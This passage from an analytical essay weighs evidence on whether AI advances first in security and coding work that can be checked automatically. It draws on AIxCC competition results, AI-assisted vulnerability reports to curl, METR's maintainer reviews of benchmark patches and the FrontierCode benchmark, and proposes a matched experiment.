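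The final required more than a crash. A system had to either crash its opponent's program with agreed values in two of the processor's registers, which stood in for taking control of the computer, or extract four bytes from a secret page of memory, which stood in for stealing data. Both are closer to a real attack than the crashes that counted in AIxCC.

These checks meet Wei's conditions for a good training task at least as well as AIxCC's do. They were automatic, tested a repair's behaviour more thoroughly, and gave partial credit to a replacement that passed only some of the functionality tests.

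They still had weaknesses. One team's attacks degraded the performance of opponents' programs by putting them into endless loops. A system that did nothing in the final also kept earning points, and earned more if nobody successfully attacked its programs.

The 2016 systems found flaws. *Scores as of this round*, an official record from the final, shows that two competitors, DeepRed and TECHx, were the first to prove a vulnerability in one program. But Kim and colleagues describe the contest as a proof of concept on simplified programs and a contrived computer architecture. The systems relied on techniques such as fuzzing and symbolic execution, which solves equations to find inputs that reach a chosen part of the program.

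Good automatic checks existed nine years before the AIxCC final, so they can't by themselves explain why the advance came when it did. Language models are the obvious new factor, but better fuzzers and ready-made harnesses for hundreds of projects also appeared in those years. The two contests used such different software that we can't separate the effects of these changes by comparing their results.

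AIxCC allows a cleaner comparison because the laboratory fuzzer and the finalists' systems faced the same 63 flaws and much the same crash test. The systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. A difference in checking can't explain that gap, so the systems' search methods and resources must have produced it.

The history counts against the sufficiency claim only if the claim is supposed to hold for any kind of AI. Wei ties the importance of checks to reinforcement learning "that finally works in a general sense". On this view, the checks of 2016 were of limited use because nobody yet had a training method that could exploit them. That is plausible, but it narrows the claim to say that checks are enough only when combined with a capable learner, which is close to Heelan's more guarded position that a check is necessary but not enough.

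### Finding flaws and patching them

Some answers in the competition were somewhat easier to check than others, which allows a few rough tests of the claim that AI does better where checks are better. A crash is strong evidence that a proof of vulnerability works, while passing tests is weaker evidence that a patch is correct. If the claim is right, the systems should have found more flaws than they repaired, and they did find 54 and repair 43.

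The systems would almost certainly have found more flaws than they patched, however good the checks were. They wrote most of their patches in response to proofs, so a flaw that nobody found usually went unpatched. It is fairer to compare the share of planted flaws that the systems found, 86%, with the share of those found flaws that they patched, 80%. With four more patches, the second figure would have been higher than the first.

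Even this comparison is hard to interpret. A patch was worth three times as much as a proof, so teams had a reason to put more effort into patching. There is also no common scale for comparing how hard it is to find a flaw with how hard it is to repair one.

In the laboratory experiment, Claude Code's success rate was 84% under the automatic checks, close to the finalists' discovery rate, but fell to 52% after expert review. AI therefore looks about as good at patching vulnerabilities as at finding them when tests judge the patches, but much worse at patching when experts do.

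This drop fits the ordering claim, since the agent did well on the requirements it could check and worse on the others. But the experts reviewed only patches that had passed the automatic checks, so their review could lower the success rate but not raise it. Any extra requirement would probably have lowered it, even one that a computer could check.

A better test would give an agent an extra check and measure whether its patches improve. Iranmanesh and colleagues came close when they turned successful attacks on a patch into new tests. Their final patches blocked more attacks than Claude Code's single attempts did, which suggests the extra check helped. But their system also had more chances to revise its work, which could explain part of the gain.

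### Checks that only the organisers could run

A system could run nearly the whole crash test before it submitted a proof, but only the organisers could test a patch against other teams' proofs. If access to the check matters, proofs should have been accurate more often than patches. The table uses Zhang and colleagues' published accuracy rates, and its last row pools the counted submissions of all seven teams.

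| Team | Accurate proofs | Accurate patches |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 100% | 84% |
| Trail of Bits | 90% | 79% |
| Theori | 62% | 32% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 80% | 23% |
| Shellphish | 90% | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 91% | 75% |
| Lacrosse | 100% | 33% |
| All teams | 84% | 49% |

Six of the seven teams fit the prediction, but the pooled gap of 35 points is misleading because Theori and Fuzzing Brain submitted most of the patches, including bursts of bad ones. Without those two teams, the rates are 93% for proofs and 82% for patches.

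The scoring rules probably explain part of the remaining gap. A duplicate patch counted as inaccurate, while a duplicate proof was not counted. Patches were also worth more, which made it more tempting to submit doubtful ones.

Shellphish's perfect record shows how much strategy affected these rates. Shellphish had only 11 counted patches, and Zhang and colleagues think its strict filtering and the particular challenges it patched probably explain the result. A cautious system can partly make up for a missing check by submitting fewer patches.

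The change in rules between the two rounds allows another comparison, and this one goes against the prediction. In the final, but not in the earlier round, a patch had to stop other teams' proofs, which the system had never seen. Yet the share of discovered flaws that the systems patched rose from 15 of 22 (68%) to 43 of 54 (80%). Better models and another year of engineering could easily have outweighed the loss of a check that systems could run themselves, so this is weak evidence against the ordering claim, though no weaker than much of the evidence for it.

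### C and Java

Once a system has an input that causes a failure, the organisers can confirm the failure about as reliably in Java as in C. If the systems' success depends only on how reliably failures can be confirmed, they should have done equally well in both languages.

The competing systems seem to have found a larger share of the planted flaws in C than in Java, and the gap was far wider for the laboratory fuzzer. But all the repairs of real vulnerabilities that CyberScoop reports were in Java.

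Differences in difficulty could explain most of this. Zhang and colleagues say the Java flaws were harder for a fuzzer because the inputs had to follow more complicated formats, many flaws caused timeouts or memory failures, and the standard starting inputs were worse. Of the 40 C flaws, 21 were in Wireshark, shadowsocks-libev and systemd. The organisers intended the flaws in these three projects to test patching and the handling of duplicates, and made most of them easy to find.

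The failed repairs are more revealing. Seven of the planted Java flaws went unrepaired by both the finalists' systems and the two laboratory agents. Four were endless loops. The others were an integer overflow, a search pattern that could take an extremely long time to process, and a disguised backdoor that crashed the Java virtual machine. Zhang and colleagues explain that patching agents depend heavily on the chain of function calls in a crash report, and that timeouts and virtual-machine crashes provide little useful information.

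A reliable check can therefore still give little help. After a failed repair of an endless loop, the system learns that the program still hangs, but not where the mistake is. The two cryptographic flaws that nobody found in curl posed a similar problem, because the crash test could not show a system which calculation was wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest using tools to verify the intermediate steps.

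Wei's conditions don't cover how much a check reveals about why something failed. These cases suggest that this matters too, although the flaws may also have been hard to repair or reach for other reasons.

### True reports and false alarms

Within the scored contest, the reports of suspected flaws come closest to a comparison between checkable and uncheckable answers. A crash could confirm that a report was true, but no test could show as reliably that a report was a false alarm. If the ordering claim is right, results should be better on the eight true reports than on the five false alarms.

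The prediction came true by design for the three teams that never answered "incorrect", so their results provide little evidence about whether their language models could have recognised a false alarm.

Two teams that let a language model judge the reports did better on the false alarms than these designs could. At least two of 42-b3yond-6ug's 10 right answers must have been on false alarms, as must at least one of Shellphish's nine. With so few reports, luck is hard to rule out, since a system that guessed at random would get 10 or more right about 5% of the time.

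The teams had little reason to try harder on assessments, which were worth so few points. Their choices still show why the ordering claim is generally hard to test. If engineers put less effort into work they can't check, AI will do worse at that work even if it is no harder for AI to learn.

### What follows for each claim

The results modestly support the sufficiency claim. The competition was a fair test of it, but the systems had a good chance of succeeding even if the claim was false, and the 2016 contest suggests that a check is not enough without a capable system to use it. The support also applies mainly to finding crashes. Patching does not fully meet Wei's condition that a check should closely track the quality of an answer, so successes and failures in patching provide little evidence about the claim as Wei states it.

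The nine planted flaws that no system found do not yet refute the sufficiency claim. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions "in the next few years", and the final took place in the same year as the essay. If well-funded systems still miss newly written flaws of the same kinds some years from now, that will be strong evidence against the claim.

The headline results assume the ordering claim more than they test it. Comparisons within the competition slightly favour the claim, mostly because proofs were more accurate than patches, but differences in difficulty, scoring and effort explain this pattern at least as well. The comparisons therefore justify only a very small increase in confidence in the claim.

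The results barely test the training claim. Team Atlanta's experiment with its own small model was too limited to settle the question, and no team compared commercial models trained with and without automatic checks. The systems would have benefited from running checks during the contest even if the models had been trained without them.

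## Evidence from work without an automatic check

A program with a missing permission check runs normally, so the AI Cyber Challenge could not measure how well AI finds such flaws. By late 2026 AI systems had found many of them in real software, and reviewers have published some of their verdicts on these findings.

### Flaws that cause no crash

Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws and publishes running totals. Anthropic (2026) counts 37,966 candidate flaws for the year to 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 (94.2%) to be valid.

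The company also lists 95 public CVE records, with a bug class for each. The table groups these classes by whether a general-purpose detector like those in AIxCC could report them.

| Type of flaw | Records | Could a detector report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and integer errors | 68 | Usually |
| Authentication, permissions, certificates, signatures and encryption | 14 | No |
| Injected commands, code or queries, and attacker-chosen file paths or connections | 8 | Often |
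| Endless loops or recursion | 2 | Usually |
| Other | 3 | Sometimes |

Some of the 14 flaws in authentication, permissions and cryptography were serious, including the following three, which don't crash the program. In the chat server Rocket.Chat, an attacker could get administrator permissions without logging in. In Gitea, which hosts source code, a key meant for one repository gave access to data in others. A flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL let attackers forge the certificates that prove a server's identity.

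These discoveries show that AI can do security work for which no sanitizer exists. The small share of such flaws, 14 out of 95, is not evidence that AI is worse at finding them, because Anthropic chose which projects to search, and many are written in C, where memory errors are common. To compare fairly, we would need to know how many flaws of each type the software contained, or at least how often reviewers rejected reports of each type, but Anthropic's 94.2% covers all types together.

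That figure is also generous because it includes duplicates of known bugs and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, such as those outside the project's threat model. Severity was harder for the models to judge than validity. In May 2026 Anthropic reported on 1,752 findings that its model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, found 90.6% of them valid but agreed with the rating for only 62.4%.

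The firms reproduce each issue before they confirm it, and they can do this even when the issue does not cause a crash. To confirm the Rocket.Chat flaw, a tester can try to become an administrator without a password. An AI agent with a running copy of the program could write the same test once it had thought of the rule that the program might break. The finds are therefore evidence about work without a ready-made check, but much weaker evidence about work that nobody can check by running code.

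### Memory errors in OpenSSL

People often cite the flaws AI has found in OpenSSL as a sign of the technology's progress. Fort reports in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that the security company Aisle found three of the four flaws in OpenSSL's September 2025 release, all 12 in January 2026 and five of the seven in April. Fort works for Aisle, but OpenSSL's own lists also credit the company.

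Some of these 20 flaws were ordinary memory errors, so the total is weak evidence about work that can't be checked automatically. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* describes one from January in which missing validation could lead to a buffer overflow, and its *Vulnerabilities 3.4* describes one from April in which a program could use memory it had already released.

The April flaw affected OpenSSL versions back to 1.1.1, so the copy in the AIxCC final almost certainly contained it. None of the seven systems reported it, perhaps because it appears only in an uncommon configuration that no harness used. A flaw that is easy to check in principle can therefore be impossible to check with the tools supplied.

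### What curl's maintainers received

The maintainers of curl have been describing the quality of AI-assisted reports since a time when those reports were still poor. They check reports by human judgement. Stenberg (2025) explains in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that a team of seven experienced maintainers assesses each report, which takes from hours to several days.

As of May 2025, curl had not received any valid security reports made with AI help, according to a post by Stenberg that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Stenberg's slides for his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) analyze a typical bad report, which named a function that did not exist and included a made-up crash and debugger session.

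Running curl once would have shown that report was false. The early failures therefore also occurred in work that had an automatic check. A good check existed for many of the false claims, but the people sending them had not used it.

curl stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026. After it reopened its usual reporting channel in March, the maintainers confirmed around 15% or 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, slightly more than in 2024, although reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, adds that almost every report now involved AI. By October worthless reports had practically disappeared, and Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, called the AI-assisted ones "typically accurate and correct".

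This is fast progress on work that people have to judge. Better models probably explain much of it, but ending the payments also removed a reason to send junk. The reports had also become easier to check, because AI tools now often supply a reproducer, a script that makes the problem happen. Stenberg says that writing one used to be complicated work for a reporter and now takes "a prompt or two".

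Most of the confirmed flaws were not memory errors. By mid-November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and Stenberg (2026), in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, attributes only 14 of them to mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. One of the other 67 concerned cookies, small pieces of data that websites store in a browser or in a program like curl. A site should be able to set cookies for its own domain, but not for every address ending in `co.uk`. curl enforced this rule unless the addresses ended in an extra dot. It then accepted the cookie and could later send it to unrelated sites.

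Memory errors did not dominate the first large wave of valid reports, which counts somewhat against the claim that AI learned to find them long before other flaws. But fuzzers had been searching curl for memory errors for years, so there were probably fewer left to find. The 67 may also include flaws such as endless loops, which AIxCC's checks could detect. And the curl project does not publish how many of the 81 were found by AI, though AI must have helped with most of them.

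### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one message, together with reproducers. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the maintainers' verdicts:

- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- Another 36 were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
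- One had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 cases the scanner reported as vulnerabilities, 41 (91%) were real problems, but only five (11%) were vulnerabilities. The next table compares these rates with Anthropic's other results.

| Findings by Anthropic's models | Reviewers | Reviewed | Real problem | Accepted as claimed |
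|---|---|---|---|---|
| All severities, to November 2026 | Outside firms | 6,376 | 94% | Not given |
| Rated high or critical, to May 2026 | Mostly outside firms | 1,752 | 91% | 62% |
| Claimed vulnerabilities in curl | curl's maintainers | 45 | 91% | 11% |

The 94% and the 11% mostly measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. A reproducer, like a crash in AIxCC, can show that a program misbehaves, but not whether the misbehaviour endangers anyone. Stenberg explains that many recent reports describe combinations of options that no real user would choose.

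This is the best evidence from bug-finding for the ordering claim, since the models did well on the part that can be checked by running code and badly on the part that needs judgement. But the gap may overstate the difference in skill. Few bugs are vulnerabilities, so if a tool reports every borderline case, only a small share of its reports will be confirmed as vulnerabilities, even if it could rank the cases well. curl had also recently raised its requirements for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Human reporters are bad at telling vulnerabilities from other bugs too, according to Stenberg, so the task may simply be hard.

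A smaller example points the same way. In June, a security engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl in cooperation with OpenAI and listed 22 issues. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, writes that a week later the maintainers were treating one as a confirmed vulnerability, though they might have confirmed others afterwards.

The most serious curl flaw of the year was a memory error found by Anthropic's scanner. Curl could keep using released memory during an upload, and under rare conditions a malicious server could exploit this to run its own code on the user's computer. The report included a complete environment for reproducing the attack, and the maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours. They still had to judge its severity, and they chose high over critical because they thought a real attack would usually only crash the program.

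### Grading the same code by tests and by maintainers

The bug-finding results compare different flaws in different software. Researchers can also study the effect of checks by grading the same AI-written code twice, once with tests and once by asking a maintainer whether the project should accept it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, first tried this in 2025 with one model and 18 tasks, using its own staff as reviewers. A larger METR study (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade patches for 500 real issues from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 patches, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

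They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust for how strict and inconsistent the reviewers were. If maintainers approved 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their scores from maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches had poor style, but others broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't solve the problem. The tests were rarely too strict in this sample. Maintainers checked 27 issues for this and found only one where they would have accepted a patch that failed the tests. As OpenAI points out, overly strict tests are more of a problem in some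 other benchmarks, because developers wrote those tests to validate one particular change.

The 24-point gap is weaker support for the ordering claim than it looks. METR counted a patch as acceptable only if it passed both the tests and the review, so this score could hardly have been higher than the score from the tests alone. The human patches help correct for this, but the people who wrote them could revise them after feedback from reviewers, while each model had one attempt.

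The rate of improvement is more relevant, because the ordering claim is about which skills models acquire first. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. This fits the claim, but METR calls the result shaky. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at release. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, scores from maintainers rose faster than test scores.

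### When judgement becomes a check

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the benchmark FrontierCode to assess whether a maintainer would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes version 1.0, for which maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote down what they would require. The benchmark applies their criteria using tests, limits on the size and location of the change, and language models. The maintainers do not review the models' answers themselves. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero.

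In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 was asked to add a function that prints warnings and use it throughout the program. For warnings several lines long, the model called the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was correct, so no test of the program's behaviour would catch the problem. But if a developer later changed where the function sends its output, the remaining lines would still go to the old place.

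In June 2026 the best score on the 100 hardest tasks was 34.3%, by Claude Opus 4.8. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on version 1.1 by late October. The two versions differ, but a gain of about 20 points in less than five months suggests rapid progress on work that ordinary tests grade poorly. This counts against any form of the ordering claim in which such work would lag by years.

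Version 2.0 is harder. It includes security patches and requires more thoroughness, such as fixing every instance of a bug when the instructions mention only one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, down from 53.3% on version 1.1. Some weaker models lost much more. Kimi K3, for example, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The stricter judgement might explain these drops, but the tasks also need larger changes in larger programs, and we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

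FrontierCode also makes the thesis harder to test. It turned part of a maintainer's judgement into an automatic check, much as Wei suggests doing with an answer key. A defender of the thesis can say that AI improved because the work had become checkable, while a critic can say that the work still depends on judgement and AI improved anyway. To settle this, both sides would have to agree, before seeing the results, on which tasks count as checkable.

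### A matched test

None of this evidence holds difficulty constant. A better experiment would use new flaws, written so that those with and without an automatic check are otherwise as similar as possible:

1. Security experts plant flaws in pairs in private copies of real projects. One flaw in each pair triggers a sanitizer through a supplied harness. The other breaks a rule, such as who may delete a document, without causing a crash.
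2. Other experts look for the flaws by reading the code, without AI or sanitizers. The organisers keep only pairs whose two flaws take these experts about the same time to find.
3. Every model gets the same budget and tools, and may submit up to three reports per task. Some tasks contain no planted flaw, so that the experiment also measures false reports.
4. Experts grade every report, including those that a crash has already confirmed. The organisers first rewrite the reports in a common format and remove crash logs, so the graders don't know which model wrote a report or whether it had a check.
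5. The organisers publish their predictions and their method of analysis before any model runs.

Matching flaws by how long people take to find them is imperfect, because a flaw that is hard for people may be easy for a model that has seen thousands of similar ones. The organisers could reduce this problem by giving each model every flaw in two separate runs, one with a check and one without. For a permission flaw, the check would be a harness that crashes if a forbidden action succeeds. Because the harness reveals the rule, the organisers would have to state the same rule in words in the runs without it. For a memory flaw, they would withhold the sanitizer in the runs without a check, and choose overflows too small to crash an ordinary build.

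Suppose the results looked like one of these two invented cases:

| Run | Case 1: memory flaws | Case 1: permission flaws | Case 2: memory flaws | Case 2: permission flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a check | 85% | 80% | 85% | 55% |
| Without a check | 60% | 55% | 80% | 50% |

In case 1, having the check adds 25 points for both types of flaw, and the type itself makes little difference. Checks would then matter mainly as a tool during the search. In case 2, the check adds only 5 points, but the models score 30 points higher on memory flaws with or without it. They might have learned this skill by training against sanitizers or from the many published examples of memory errors, and the experiment could not show which.

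An agent that can run the program might also write its own check, as the reporters of curl flaws now do. The organisers should allow this but record when it happens. If the best models routinely build a good check from a written rule, whether work comes with an automatic check will matter less for them than the thesis implies.

The experiment would need more flaws than AIxCC had. For a standard statistical test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, the approximate number of flaws needed in each group is

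n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. To distinguish 80% from 60%, the organisers would need about 80 flaws of each type. To distinguish 80% from 70%, they would need about 290. Comparing the flaws within pairs might reduce these numbers somewhat, but running a model repeatedly on the same flaw does not replace having more flaws.

Grading would take a lot of expert time but would be feasible. With 160 flaws, three models, two runs each and up to three reports per run, experts would have at most 2,880 reports to read, plus those from the tasks without a flaw. Contrast Security estimates 30 minutes of an engineer's time per finding, according to Stenberg's slides. At that rate, the 2,880 reports would take 1,440 hours, or twice that with two graders per report.

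The organisers could register the flaws in advance without revealing them by copying a method from Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a code computed from its details, long before it publishes the details. Anyone can later recompute the hash to confirm that nobody changed the text. If the organisers did this with their list of flaws, no model could train on the list, and nobody could later reclassify an awkward flaw as unsolvable or uncheckable.

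The registered predictions should say which results would count against each claim. Reasonable ones might be:

| Claim | Results that would support it | Results that would damage it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The newest models find nearly all the flaws that have a check, including the hardest | Well-funded models still miss many of these flaws after several more generations |
| Ordering | Models do at least 20 points better on flaws with a check, and reach a 50% success rate on them at least one generation earlier | The two rates are close enough to rule out a 20-point lead, or models do better on flaws without a check |
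| Training | A model trained against checks improves more than an identical one trained without them | Both improve by about the same amount |

A 10-point lead in a test with 80 pairs would fall between these outcomes and be weak evidence either way. Testing the claim about which skill came first also requires results from several generations of models, because one set of scores can't show the order.

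To test the training claim, researchers would train two copies of an open model on the same flaws with the same amount of computing, one with rewards from sanitizers and the other on solutions written by experts. Both copies would then attempt the new pairs. If the copy trained with sanitizers improved just as much on permission flaws, the training claim would still hold, but the ordering claim would have much less support because skills learned on checkable work would carry over to the rest.
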